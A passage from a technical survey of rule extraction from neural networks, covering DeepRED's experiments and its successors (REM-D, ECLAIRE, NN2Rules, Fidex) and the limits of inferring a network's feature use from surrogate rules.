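Merging also discards the structure that made the network compact. With trees like those in the table, the unmerged descriptions of the eight-input network have 98 terms. The merged rules have 1,024, because 128 input combinations have an odd number of ones and each needs all eight terms. For sixteen inputs, the unmerged descriptions would have 218 terms and the merged rules 524,288. Zilke considered a version of DeepRED that uses brackets to show how the network forms each decision, but left it for future work.

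### Pruning the inputs first

Zilke and colleagues make the problem smaller by removing unimportant inputs before they extract any rules. They borrow this step from RxREN, an earlier pedagogical method. The algorithm sets one input at a time to zero in every training case and counts how many predictions become wrong. It then removes inputs in order, starting with the lowest count and removing those with equal counts together, as long as the network's accuracy doesn't fall by more than a chosen allowance. To remove an input, it sets all the input's weights to zero without retraining the network.

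The count is a measure of model reliance. It resembles the ratio of Fisher and colleagues, except that the feature is replaced with zero instead of a randomly drawn value. The choice of zero can matter a lot. A pixel in the corner of an image is usually zero anyway, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. For a feature whose values all lie near 100, zero would be far outside the training data, and the count might be a poor measure of how the network uses the feature on real data.

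In a preliminary test, Zilke pruned input pixels from a network trained on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Removing 204 pixels raised the error on test images only from 4.67% to 4.95%. Removing 429 raised it to 12.45%.

### The 2016 experiments

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks against a pedagogical baseline, a C4.5 tree trained on the same cases with each network's predictions as labels. Unlike TREPAN, the baseline generated no new inputs.

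For each network, they planned 36 runs of DeepRED, one for each combination of three stopping rules for C4.5, three pruning settings (none, or an allowance of 5% or 10%) and four amounts of training data, from 10% to 100%. They left out runs in which pruning removed no inputs. Each run could use at most 10,000 MB of memory and 24 hours.

| Network | Units per layer | Test accuracy | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
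|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| artif-I | 5-10-5-2 | 99.4% | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| artif-II | 5-10-5-2 | 99.0% | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| letter | 16-40-30-26 | 97.3% | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| MNIST | 784-10-5-2 | 98.8% | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| parity | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 100% | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 65 of the 141 runs (46%) failed. All 54 memory failures happened during merging. The networks were tiny even by 2016 standards. Two thirds of the runs for artif-I, which had only five inputs and 15 hidden units, still ran out of memory, so the number of inputs is not the only obstacle.

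Pruning often determined whether a run succeeded. It also shortened the rules in every case where the unpruned run and the run with a 5% allowance both finished, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Fidelity showed no clear downward trend.

### Handwritten digits

Zilke and colleagues say the MNIST network separates ones from other digits, but a footnote in Zilke's thesis gives the digit as 0, and the number of images is consistent with 0.

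Only four of the 21 runs succeeded, and all four used pruning. One run without pruning produced 275,104 rules from 10% of the training data, but the calculation of their fidelity did not finish within 24 hours.

The successful runs produced rule sets of extremely different sizes. In one, DeepRED extracted a single rule with a single term, which agreed with the network on 87% of the test images. One pixel can do this well probably because the middle of a handwritten 0 is blank. In another run, the rules reached a fidelity of 94% but had 120,426 terms, about 15,000 times as many as the baseline's eight. The baseline, which doesn't look inside the network, also reached about 94%.

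### Parity

DeepRED did best on the parity network. Zilke and colleagues gave it 150 of the 256 possible inputs and tested the rules on the other 106. Using all 150 training cases, it extracted rules that matched the network perfectly and had the expected 1,024 terms. With 75 cases, its fidelity was still above 90%. The baseline never did better than chance. Changing any one bit of an input reverses the correct answer, so the training cases most similar to a new case are often misleading.

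DeepRED can succeed with fewer cases because each block has only two inputs, and so only four combinations to learn. Zilke argues that in the best case four training cases are enough for a network with four inputs. His example is 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110, which include every combination of x1 and x2 and every combination of x3 and x4. But C4.5 can use any unit in the layer below, including units from the wrong block, so four cases are enough only if it happens to choose the right ones. In this example, n12 and a34 are both on only for 0011, so either fits the training data equally well when C4.5 describes d12. If it picks a34, the rules will be wrong for inputs such as 0111.

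The comparison is also limited as evidence against pedagogical methods, because the baseline failed because it couldn't generate new cases, and some pedagogical methods can. BIO-RE, which Zilke includes in a survey of earlier work, generates every combination of binary inputs and labels them with the network. Eight inputs require only 256 predictions, after which an exact set of rules is easy to write down. Enumeration becomes impossible with many inputs, and a decompositional method could have an advantage there. However, Zilke built this network by hand so that each unit computes a clean logical function, and a trained network may not divide the problem so neatly.

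### Winning on artif-I and losing on artif-II

The two artificial data sets have known rules, so they show more clearly where DeepRED succeeds. In both, x1 is 0, 0.5 or 1, x2 is a multiple of 0.25 between 0 and 1, and the other three features are random numbers between 0 and 1. In artif-I, a case belongs to class A if any of these conditions holds, and otherwise to class B:

- x1 = x2
- x1 > x2 and x3 > 0.4
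- x3 > x4, x4 > x5 and x2 > 0

In artif-II, the last condition is simply x5 > 0.8, so x4 has no effect.

Zilke and colleagues expected DeepRED to outperform the baseline on artif-I because decision trees can't easily represent comparisons such as x3 > x4, and it did. One of its rule sets had a fidelity of about 93% with four rules and 12 terms, while a comparable baseline rule set had about 92% with 35 rules and 265 terms. They suggest that DeepRED could use the network's inner structure to describe its behaviour efficiently.

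The rules suggest a different explanation. They don't contain x4 or x5, because pruning had removed both. Only the last condition uses these two features, and it changes the class of about 7% of all cases. Rules that ignore it can therefore agree with an accurate network on at most about 93% of cases, which is almost exactly the fidelity that Zilke reports. The pruning step deleted the difficult comparisons, so DeepRED didn't find a compact way to express them. The baseline had no pruning step, and a fairer test would have given it the same pruned inputs.

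The pruning measure is also awkward in this example because an input's measured importance depends on which others have been removed. If the network follows the true conditions exactly, setting x4 to zero makes about 7% of its predictions wrong, because x4 can then never exceed x5. Setting x5 to zero instead makes about 15% wrong, because the condition x4 > x5 then always holds. But setting both to zero makes only 7% wrong. An allowance of 10% is therefore enough to remove x4 and then x5, even though setting x5 alone to zero would exceed it.

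The last of the four rules seems to contain a misprint. As printed, it assigns class B if x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0.75 and x3 ≤ 0.38. This covers every case that the third rule covers, so removing the third rule would change nothing. Yet Zilke reports that removing any rule lowers the fidelity by at least 4 percentage points. If the last rule began with x1 > 0.5 instead, the four rules would be consistent with both this statement and the reported fidelity.

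On artif-II, the baseline had much higher fidelity with shorter rules. Zilke and colleagues say that the network's inner structure seemed to cause problems for DeepRED, but they don't explain why. Part of the reason is probably that the baseline can represent the conditions of artif-II directly in a single tree, while DeepRED has to approximate hidden units that compute weighted sums and then combine the approximations. Pruning also helped less here. The condition on x5 changes the class of about 11% of cases, so removing x5 would probably have exceeded even the 10% allowance.

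### More data and the network's mistakes

More training data didn't reliably improve DeepRED. On artif-II and the letter data, where the network recognises one letter from 16 numerical measurements of its image, fidelity rose when the share of training data increased from 10% to 25%, but often fell with larger shares. Extra data helped the baseline more often. Zilke and colleagues don't identify the cause.

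The letter network provides some evidence that DeepRED follows the network and not just the data. DeepRED's rules agreed with the network about 3 percentage points more often than with the true labels, as expected if they also reproduced some of the network's mistakes. The artificial and MNIST networks can't provide this evidence because they made too few mistakes for fidelity and accuracy to differ much.

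## Rule extraction methods since DeepRED

Most of DeepRED's failed runs ran out of memory while merging rules, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Later methods merge rules more efficiently, but some hidden units may have no short description for any algorithm to find.

### REM-D on breast cancer data

Shams, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *REM*, extracted rules from networks that classify breast tumours and combined them with rules from tree-based models so that clinicians could check the result against their own knowledge. Their extraction algorithm, REM-D, is a modified version of DeepRED. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) explain in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* that REM-D replaces C4.5 with its successor C5.0 and saves memory by merging each set of rules as soon as it is ready. The running time can still grow exponentially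 with the depth of the network, because REM-D substitutes term by term as DeepRED does.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the two algorithms on METABRIC, a breast cancer data set, using networks with hidden layers of 128 and 16 units. The networks predicted a tumour's subtype from its gene activity. One task used subtypes that pathologists identify by staining the tissue for certain proteins, and the other used subtypes they identify from the tissue's structure. Each experiment used five-fold cross-validation, extracting rules once per fold.

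For the staining subtypes, REM-D's rules agreed with the network on 92.3% of test cases. REM-D produced 1,573 rules on average and took 155 seconds. DeepRED, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had also upgraded to C5.0, had the same fidelity but produced 4,141 rules on average and took 329 seconds. For the tissue subtypes, both had a fidelity of about 89%, but REM-D produced 71 rules and DeepRED produced 599.

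The average of 1,573 rules does not represent a typical run. The standard deviation across the five runs was 2,936, which is possible only if one run produced more than 5,900 rules and the other four averaged fewer than 480. Substitution multiplies the sizes of the trees, so a few extra branches in one tree can greatly increase the total number of rules.

### ECLAIRE and polynomial running time

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then dropped the term-by-term substitution. Their own algorithm, ECLAIRE, works as follows:

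1. Run the training cases through the network and record its predictions and the activations in every hidden layer.
2. For each hidden layer separately, fit a C5.0 tree that predicts the network's output from that layer's activations. Turn the tree into rules.
3. Treat the whole if-part of each rule as a single yes-or-no target, and label every training case by whether it satisfies all the terms.
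4. Fit a tree that predicts this label directly from the inputs. Keep its rules for "yes" and give them the class of the original rule.
5. Pool the rules from all the layers. To classify a new case, let every rule that applies to it vote.

Steps 3 and 4 avoid the exponential growth. Suppose a rule about the third hidden layer has three terms, and that describing a single term takes four rules, as does describing the whole if-part. As in the earlier example, DeepRED can then produce 64 rules about the second layer alone, which it still has to expand down to the inputs. ECLAIRE fits one tree to the whole if-part and gets four rules about the inputs. If the layer has a second rule of the same kind, the total is eight. The rule counts are added instead of multiplied, and each rule goes through at most one substitution.

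This also limits the running time. A tree fitted to N training cases has at most N leaves, so each layer gives at most N rules, and each rule needs one more tree. The time to fit a tree with C5.0 grows like N²·m, where m is the largest number of units in a layer. With d hidden layers, the bound on the total time therefore grows like d·N³·m, so doubling the training data multiplies it by eight.

The experiments covered six tasks. The simplest, a version of XOR, had 1,000 random points with ten features between 0 and 1. The class depended on whether exactly one of the first two features was above 0.5. MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle physics data sets with 19,020 and 130,065 cases. The letters task has 26 classes. The pedagogical baseline was a C5.0 tree trained on the network's predictions. Each entry below gives the fidelity, the average number of rules and the running time in seconds.

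| Task | ECLAIRE | REM-D | Pedagogical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4% / 87 / 4 | 88.2% / 3,337 / 116 | 53.0% / 1 / 0.2 |
| Breast cancer, staining | 94.7% / 48 / 61 | 92.3% / 1,573 / 155 | 93.0% / 22 / 21 |
| Breast cancer, tissue | 89.4% / 30 / 54 | 89.4% / 71 / 129 | 89.3% / 13 / 17 |
| MAGIC | 87.4% / 396 / 58 | 81.1% / 3,617 / 356 | 85.4% / 58 / 3 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.6% / 1,485 / 2,931 | 87.3% / 1,183 / 2,981 | 94.1% / 151 / 87 |
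| Letters | 55.7% / 1,219 / 473 | 4.0% / 13,144 / 1,577 | 60.3% / 468 / 5 |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on REM-D, but by less than Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues claim when they write that it uses orders of magnitude less computation. This is roughly true on XOR, where ECLAIRE was 28 times as fast as REM-D and 94 times as fast as DeepRED. On the other datasets it was at most about six times as fast as REM-D. On MiniBooNE the two were almost equally fast, even though ECLAIRE could use six processor threads and REM-D has to work through the layers in order.

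REM-D's result on the letters is no better than guessing, but the settings explain much of that. To finish within six hours on a laptop, it could split a group of cases only if the group held at least 30% of the training data, while each letter makes up about 4%.

The comparison with the pedagogical baseline matters more because that method is much simpler. Apart from XOR, ECLAIRE's advantage in fidelity was at most 2 percentage points, and it needed two to ten times as many rules. It did worse on the letters, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with 26 classes, too few cases satisfy any one if-part for a tree to learn it well. Treating the inputs as one more layer in step 2 raised the fidelity to 64.7%. Looking inside the network therefore made a large difference only for XOR, where neither feature is informative alone and a greedy tree has no basis for choosing its first split.

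Fidelity is also a poor guide for the tissue subtypes. One class makes up 91.3% of these cases, so a rule that always predicts it would be right more often than any extracted rule set. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for random guessing. It was 77.4% for ECLAIRE, 74.5% for REM-D and 72.5% for the baseline.

ECLAIRE's rules for XOR rarely use any feature other than the two that matter, whereas many of REM-D's rules rely on the other eight. But ECLAIRE can still produce more than a thousand rules on large data sets, and because it combines its rules by voting, a reader can't always trace a prediction to a single rule. Extracting rules from half of the training data roughly halved the number of rules and the running time, and lowered fidelity by at most half a percentage point.

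### Retraining the network before extraction

In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) added a rule simplification step to DeepRED but otherwise kept it the same, and changed the network. They tried to reproduce DeepRED's success on parity, which Zilke had achieved with a hand-built network. When they trained fully connected networks with the same layers, the rules they extracted using part of the data never classified more than half of the unseen inputs correctly. The rules for the first hidden layer each depended on most of the inputs and overfitted the training data. The original result therefore depended heavily on the hand-built connections.

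Their retraining has two parts. The first removes connections one at a time, retrains the network after each removal, and restores the connection if accuracy falls by more than 1%. It starts with connections whose neighbours are still in place, so that every unit ends up with few inputs and outputs. The second part, polarisation, adds a penalty that pushes the average magnitude of each unit's activation towards 0.99. Unit outputs lie between −1 and 1, so a polarised unit is nearly always fully on or off, and a single threshold at zero is enough to describe it.

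González and colleagues tested polarisation and pruning on 20 Boolean functions with 6 to 14 inputs. One function was true if x1, x3 and x5 were on, or if x2 was on and x0, x3, x4 and x5 were off. DeepRED extracted layer-by-layer rules with 43 terms from the original network and 16 terms from the polarised and pruned one. Both sets of rules reproduce the function exactly. The original network spreads the information about x5 over two hidden units, which take four and five rules to describe, while the pruned network has one unit that represents x5.

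The two parts of the retraining, pruning and polarisation, partly conflict. Pruning makes the remaining units encode more logic and use more of their activation range, so rules with only one threshold per unit became much less accurate. Polarising the network first prevented this, but then far fewer connections could be pruned.

Retraining also helped the rules generalise. When González and colleagues extracted rules from a quarter of the possible inputs, the pruned networks gave more accurate rules than plain C4.5 on 16 of the 20 functions. Without retraining, DeepRED was not significantly better than C4.5. Every version failed on parity, with accuracies of 50% or less on unseen inputs.

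The drawback is that the rules describe the retrained network. This hardly matters in these experiments, because the original networks had learned each function perfectly and retraining could change little. On real data, the retrained network may rely on different features, so its rules may be wrong about the original network.

### Hidden units without a short description

Both DeepRED and retraining assume that rules can describe hidden units reasonably well. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tested this assumption one layer at a time. They used M-of-N rules, like those in TREPAN's trees, which hold if at least M of N conditions hold. These rules suit neural networks because each rule resembles a unit whose weights are all equal.

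For each hidden unit, they choose the threshold that tells most about the network's output, then choose thresholds for the unit's own inputs in a similar way. If an input has a negative weight, they reverse its condition. They then score each candidate rule R by

L(R) = E(R) + β·C(R),

where E is the share of cases in which the rule gives the wrong state for the unit, C is the rule's complexity, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. To measure complexity, they imagine writing the rule out as ordinary if-then rules and count the terms. A 3-of-4 rule becomes four rules with three terms each, or 12 terms. C is the logarithm of this count, divided by its largest possible value.

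Testing every set of conditions would take too long, so the search ranks the inputs by the size of their weights and considers only rules about the first N. A unit with 25 inputs then has 325 ordinary candidates, although there are more than 33 million ways to choose the conditions. This shortcut finds the best rule if the inputs can take all combinations of values, but may miss it if they are correlated.

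For example, in a network trained on small pictures of clothing, a first-layer unit receives a 5-by-5-pixel patch. With no penalty, the best rule was 5-of-13, which amounts to 6,435 terms. A mild penalty led to a 3-of-4 rule with 1.7 times the error. A heavy penalty led to a single condition with about five times the error.

In the internal layers, Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both simple and accurate enough. They conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. In the last layer, however, rules using as few as 3 of 128 units often predicted the output with more than 99% accuracy. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, also reports that generally only the final layer has simple and accurate M-of-N rules.

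This is serious evidence against methods that, like DeepRED, describe a network unit by unit, but it doesn't prove that extraction must fail. The search allows only one threshold per unit and one M-of-N rule, so a unit that fails the test might still have a short description of another kind. ECLAIRE also uses hidden layers without describing each unit separately.

The good result for the last layer also calls for some caution. If a class makes up a tenth of the cases, a rule that never predicts that class is 90% accurate. A compact rule about hidden units also contains no input features, so Odense combines the final-layer rules with importance methods that show which parts of an image activate the units in the rule. The rules explain how the network combines its last set of concepts, while the importance methods are still needed to identify which inputs matter.

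### Rules that match the network exactly

The methods described so far all approximate the network. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules that give the same prediction as the network on every possible input. DeepRED records only whether a unit's activation is above a threshold. NN2Rules also keeps how far above it is, using the fact that a ReLU outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs.

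Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. Each word below stands for 1 if it applies to the tomato and 0 otherwise:

n1 = relu(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n2 = relu(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network predicts "ripe" if n1 + n2 − 1 is positive. For yellow tomatoes of any size, both units output 0. For red ones, both output medium + big, which is 0 for a small tomato and 1 for the others. The sum is therefore 1 for red tomatoes that are medium or big and −1 for all others. This gives two rules for "ripe", one for tomatoes that are red and medium and one for those that are red and big.

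The algorithm does the same for larger networks. It divides the possible inputs of each first-layer unit into regions where the unit is either off or equal to a known weighted sum. For a unit in the next layer, it intersects the regions of the units below, adds up the formulas that apply in each intersection, and splits the intersection by whether the sum is positive.

An exact match requires every feature to be categorical and the output to be a choice between two classes. The analyst therefore has to sort numbers such as age into bins before training, and the network can't distinguish two ages in the same bin. Lal and Mithal also allow sigmoid hidden units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, but the algorithm has to approximate these by a step, so the exact match should hold only for ReLUs.

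The tests used small networks with hidden layers of 6 and 3 units on four public data sets, with numeric values sorted into three bins. The table gives the number of rules for the positive class. The short list contains only the rules that apply to at least one training case. The last column is for a decision tree trained on the network's predictions.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Full list | Short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity of tree |
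|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The full list always has a fidelity of 100%, but 12,802 rules are too many for a person to read. The short lists are more manageable but no longer exact, and they can fail where an analyst most needs them. On the nursery test cases that the network got wrong, the short list agreed with the network only 53.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the tree.

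The data sets also have so few possible inputs that exact results are easy to get without NN2Rules. For adult income, an analyst could quickly run the network on all 108,864 possible inputs and summarise the outputs. NN2Rules would be more useful on data with too many features to check every input, but Lal and Mithal didn't test such a case, and they name scalability as a problem for future work.

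The rules have another drawback for measuring feature importance. To speed up the overlapping of regions, NN2Rules assigns values to the features in a fixed order until the outcome is certain. Every rule therefore mentions the first feature, unless the network gives the same answer for all inputs. If the network ignores that feature, the list repeats the same rules for each of its values. How often a feature appears would then depend on its position in the table. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order breaks rules into longer fragments.

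### Pixels, patches and visual variety

Images have far more features than any of these data sets. In *Fidex and FidexGlo*, Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2025) handle them by ignoring the hidden layers and inserting a layer after the input that rounds each pixel to one of a fixed number of levels. The network's prediction can then change only where a pixel crosses from one level to the next, so the number of possible terms is finite. Images of 64 by 64 pixels with 255 levels have about a million possible terms.

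Fidex explains one image at a time. It starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the term that most increases the rule's fidelity on the training images it covers, stopping when all of them have the same prediction. To save time, it considers only a random 5% to 20% of the pixels and levels at each step. FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training image, ranks the resulting rules by how many images they cover, and keeps rules from the top until every training image is covered. The computation grows with the square of the number of training images, and in one case FidexGlo took about 13 hours on 128 processors.

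This makes it possible to extract rules from VGG, a 16-layer convolutional network far larger than any network DeepRED handled. Average fidelity was above 96% on handwritten digits and 93.06% on photographs of happy and unhappy faces. It was above 99% on photographs of buildings with and without cracks, using 1,104 rules with 14 terms each on average. One rule for the digit 0 requires bright pixels on the left arc and dark ones in the hole, and it was right for all 183 test images it covered.

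Single pixels make awkward features, so Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, also allow rule terms about small regions. They train one network to predict an image's class from a single patch, usually 7 by 7 pixels, and the patch's position. A second network takes the image and these predictions as input, and FidexGlo's algorithm extracts rules from that network. A term can be "the patch at this position looks like part of a 0 with a probability of at least 68%". For digits, the second network's inputs are 4,840 patch probabilities and the 784 pixels.

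They tested this on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and FER2013 faces, which they sorted into happy and not happy.

| Data set | Rules | Training images per rule | Fidelity | Test images without a rule | Fidelity on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,825 | 473 | 99.05% | 2.13% | 99.0% |
| FER2013 | 7,277 | 23.4 | 91.49% | 16.01% | 89.9% |
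| CIFAR-10 | 22,233 | 6.2 | 76.55% | 24.42% | 69.0% |

Boutay and colleagues count an image that no rule covers as agreement, because the rule set then uses the network's prediction. The last column excludes these images, which makes a large difference for CIFAR-10. When an image satisfies rules for several classes, FidexGlo keeps only the rules for the class the network predicted, which also favours agreement. These rule sets therefore can't fully replace the network, because they need its prediction in both cases.

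The number of rules grows with visual variety. Digits and faces are usually centred and similar in size, so a term about a fixed position means much the same thing in every image. A truck can be anywhere in a photograph and face any direction, and each arrangement may need its own rule. The rule set for CIFAR-10 has 22,233 rules for 50,000 training images, so it comes close to listing examples.

The patch terms also leave part of the explanation inside another network, because a reader can see which region a rule uses but not what the patch network detected there. For example, one rule for trucks requires a patch that looks somewhat like a frog, probably because of its colours.

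None of these experiments covers a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Text would make the problem of position worse, because one extra word at the start of a sentence shifts all the others. Rules based only on which words occur in the sentence would avoid this, but they would give the same result for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

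## What extracted rules show about feature importance

Extracted rules don't come with importance scores, so the analyst has to compute them, and the several ways of doing this can rank the same features differently. A harder problem is that the scores describe the proxy model, and the network may rely on other features.

### Four scores from four rules

Suppose a network and its proxy agree on all of 1,000 cases with three independent binary features. x1 is 0 in 600 cases and 1 in 400, while x2 and x3 are each 0 in half of the cases. The proxy has four rules:

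1. If x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, then class A (300 cases).
2. If x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, then class B (300 cases).
3. If x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, then class B (200 cases).
4. If x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, then class A (200 cases).

The simplest score is whether a feature appears in any rule, and all three do here. We can also measure the share of cases covered by the rules that contain a feature, which is 100% for x1, 60% for x2 and 40% for x3.

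Another way to score the features is to treat the rules as a tree that splits on x1 first and then on x2 or x3. A split's score is its reduction in Gini impurity, weighted by the share of cases that reach it. Gini impurity is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, so it is 0.5 for an even mix of two classes and 0 for a single class. The split on x1 scores 0 because both sides are still half class A. The split on x2 lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0 for 60% of the cases, so it scores 0.30, and the split on x3 scores 0.20.

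Finally, we can remove the information in a feature by replacing its value with that of another random case, as Fisher and colleagues do, and measure how far fidelity falls. The new value of x1 differs from the old one 48% of the time, and the predicted class changes in half of those cases, so fidelity falls by 24 points.

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears in a rule | yes | yes | yes |
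| Cases covered by its rules | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Reduction in impurity | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fall in fidelity (points) | 24 | 30 | 20 |

x1 ranks first by coverage, last by impurity and second by the fall in fidelity.

Coverage and impurity also depend on how the tree is arranged. A greedy algorithm would split on x2 first, because x1 alone gives no information about the class. The resulting tree would have six rules and make the same predictions, but the impurity reductions would be 0.12 for x1, 0.18 for x2 and 0.20 for x3. The fall in fidelity would not change because it depends only on the predictions, which makes it the safest of the four scores for comparing features.

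### From the proxy to the network

To draw conclusions about the network, an analyst typically reasons as follows:

1. The proxy agrees with the network on nearly all cases.
2. The proxy uses feature A.
3. Therefore, the network uses feature A.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) rely on this idea in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* when they write that a tree that approximates a model well "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". But the first premise is only about outputs, and different computations can produce the same outputs.

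Suppose a network predicts class A exactly when x1 = 1 and ignores everything else. Another feature, x2, equals x1 in 970 of 1,000 cases. A tree that splits only on x2 then has 97% fidelity. Both premises are true of x2, but the conclusion is false. All four scores give x1 no importance, although it is the only feature the network uses.

With enough data, a tree algorithm would choose x1 here, because splitting on x1 has a fidelity of 100%. But in a sample of 50 cases, there is a 22% chance that x1 and x2 never differ, in which case the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

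More data doesn't help if the network combines several features. Suppose it takes a majority vote of five independent test results, each equally likely to be positive or negative. A sixth feature, the doctor's overall grade, matches the vote in 97% of cases, but the network ignores it. Each test matches the vote in only 69% of cases, so a greedy tree splits on the grade first.

Proxies can also leave out features that matter. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a 2017 workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from ten random forests that predicted students' grades. Gender appeared in seven of the trees. In the other three cases, the forest's average predictions for male and female students still differed by 0.25 points out of 20, though some of this difference may come from other features that correlate with gender. The average difference was 0.49 points for the forests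 whose trees included gender, so a feature's absence from a tree suggests that its effect is small but doesn't rule out an effect.

Researchers usually test only the first premise. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 34 works, including DeepRED, that evaluate proxies by comparing their outputs with the model's. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) proposes a stricter test for concept-based explanations. The test builds the claimed importances into the proxy before measuring its error, which prevents an analyst from reporting importances unrelated to the proxy's predictions. But a similar test would not have caught the mistake about x2, because a proxy that gives x2 all the weight still has a fidelity of 97%.

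In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well models agreed on their outputs and on the influence of their inputs, using language models rather than rules as proxies. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each favoured one answer, then how much this changed when they removed one sentence at a time. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 for the answers but 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences.

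Part of the agreement on answers arose because two good models both favour "yes" when the correct answer is "yes". For one pair, the squared correlation was 0.66 across all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split by correct answer. Holding the correct answer fixed also narrowed the gap between the two kinds of agreement and sometimes reversed it. A single overall fidelity figure can therefore overstate how faithful a proxy is.

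### Fidelity depends on the inputs

The 97% figure measures how often the tree agrees with the network on those 1,000 cases. If x2 equals x1 in only 60% of cases at another hospital, the same tree has a fidelity of 60% there. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore defines a proxy's faithfulness relative to a "use set" of inputs and advises analysts to flag regions where the proxy is unreliable.

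The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from agreement over the entire feature space. Complete agreement would justify the inference about features, because identical functions depend on the same inputs. A single input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 shows that the tree on x2 differs from the network, but such inputs can be hard to find. The survey cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

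The few cases where a proxy and a network disagree can also be the most important. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear proxies that closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the true values less accurately than the network. Some did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Three ways to improve the inference

TREPAN generates new inputs and labels them with the network. If an analyst draws x1 and x2 independently, each with equal chances of 0 and 1, the fidelity of the tree on x2 falls to 50% and the algorithm chooses x1. This works only if the new inputs break the correlation between x1 and x2. Bastani and colleagues draw theirs from a mixture of Gaussian clusters fitted to the data. Features are independent within each cluster, but one cluster where x1 and x2 are both high and another where both are low would preserve most of the correlation. Breaking the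 correlation brings back TREPAN's problem of querying the network on inputs that never occur in practice.

Hidden-unit activations helped DeepRED recover the parity function from an incomplete set of inputs, but they don't solve the problem with x2. Suppose a hidden unit is on exactly when x1 = 1. DeepRED describes this unit only from recorded cases, so it can make the same mistake at the hidden layer, where a rule about x2 would be correct 97% of the time. Checking the weights would expose the mistake in this simple case, because those from x2 are zero, but trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero.

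Models can also have similar internal activity but rely on different inputs. Chlenski and colleagues compared attention patterns, which record how much weight a language model gives to each part of a text. The median squared correlation between two open models' average patterns was 0.904. But one model's pattern predicted the effect of removing sentences from another model's input with a median squared correlation of only 0.005.

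**Changing the feature in the network's input.** Changing only x2 never changes the network's output, which refutes the claim that the network uses x2. Changing x1 reverses every prediction. Bastani and colleagues ran checks of this kind on a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, asking four questions such as whether quitting smoking would lower a patient's predicted risk. Their tree matched the forest's answers on all four, and a competing list of rules matched on three. Four questions are far too few to estimate an error rate.

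Liu and Yang ran a much larger test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026). They trained models on data from a stroke trial and planted a flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a reversed effect of a known risk factor. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models' predictions, wrote a formula to imitate each model and listed the model's problems. The formulas had a median of 128 terms and explained an average of 97.6% of the variance in the models' outputs.

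GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it made many other claims. Of the 1,089 claims that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the planned test against the model's average behaviour. Most of the failed claims described real effects that were small, but 15% of all the checkable claims described something that Liu and Yang did not find in the model. So even an auditor that can imitate a model closely may make false claims about it, and each claim needs to be checked separately.

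Changing one feature at a time can miss redundant features. If the network outputs the majority value of three identical columns, changing any one of them never affects the output on real cases, so the analyst has to change them together. She also has to test the features that the proxy leaves out, or she would miss x1. Testing every feature measures the network's reliance on them without needing the proxy.

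The rules can still show how features combine. The diabetes tree had a branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol. Within that branch, it predicted low risk for those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, and that the doctor may have helped them lower their risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed the effect in both the data and the forest. None of the diagnoses ranked among the forest's top 40 features by a standard influence score, because the effect was limited to this group.

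### What tree extraction guarantees

To extract a tree, Bastani and colleagues start with a single leaf and split one leaf at a time. For each split, they draw new inputs that reach the leaf and label them with the model, much as TREPAN does, then choose the split that most reduces the Gini impurity.

Their theorem compares the extracted tree T with T*, the tree that the same algorithm would build from unlimited samples. For any positive ε and δ, there is a sample size n for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

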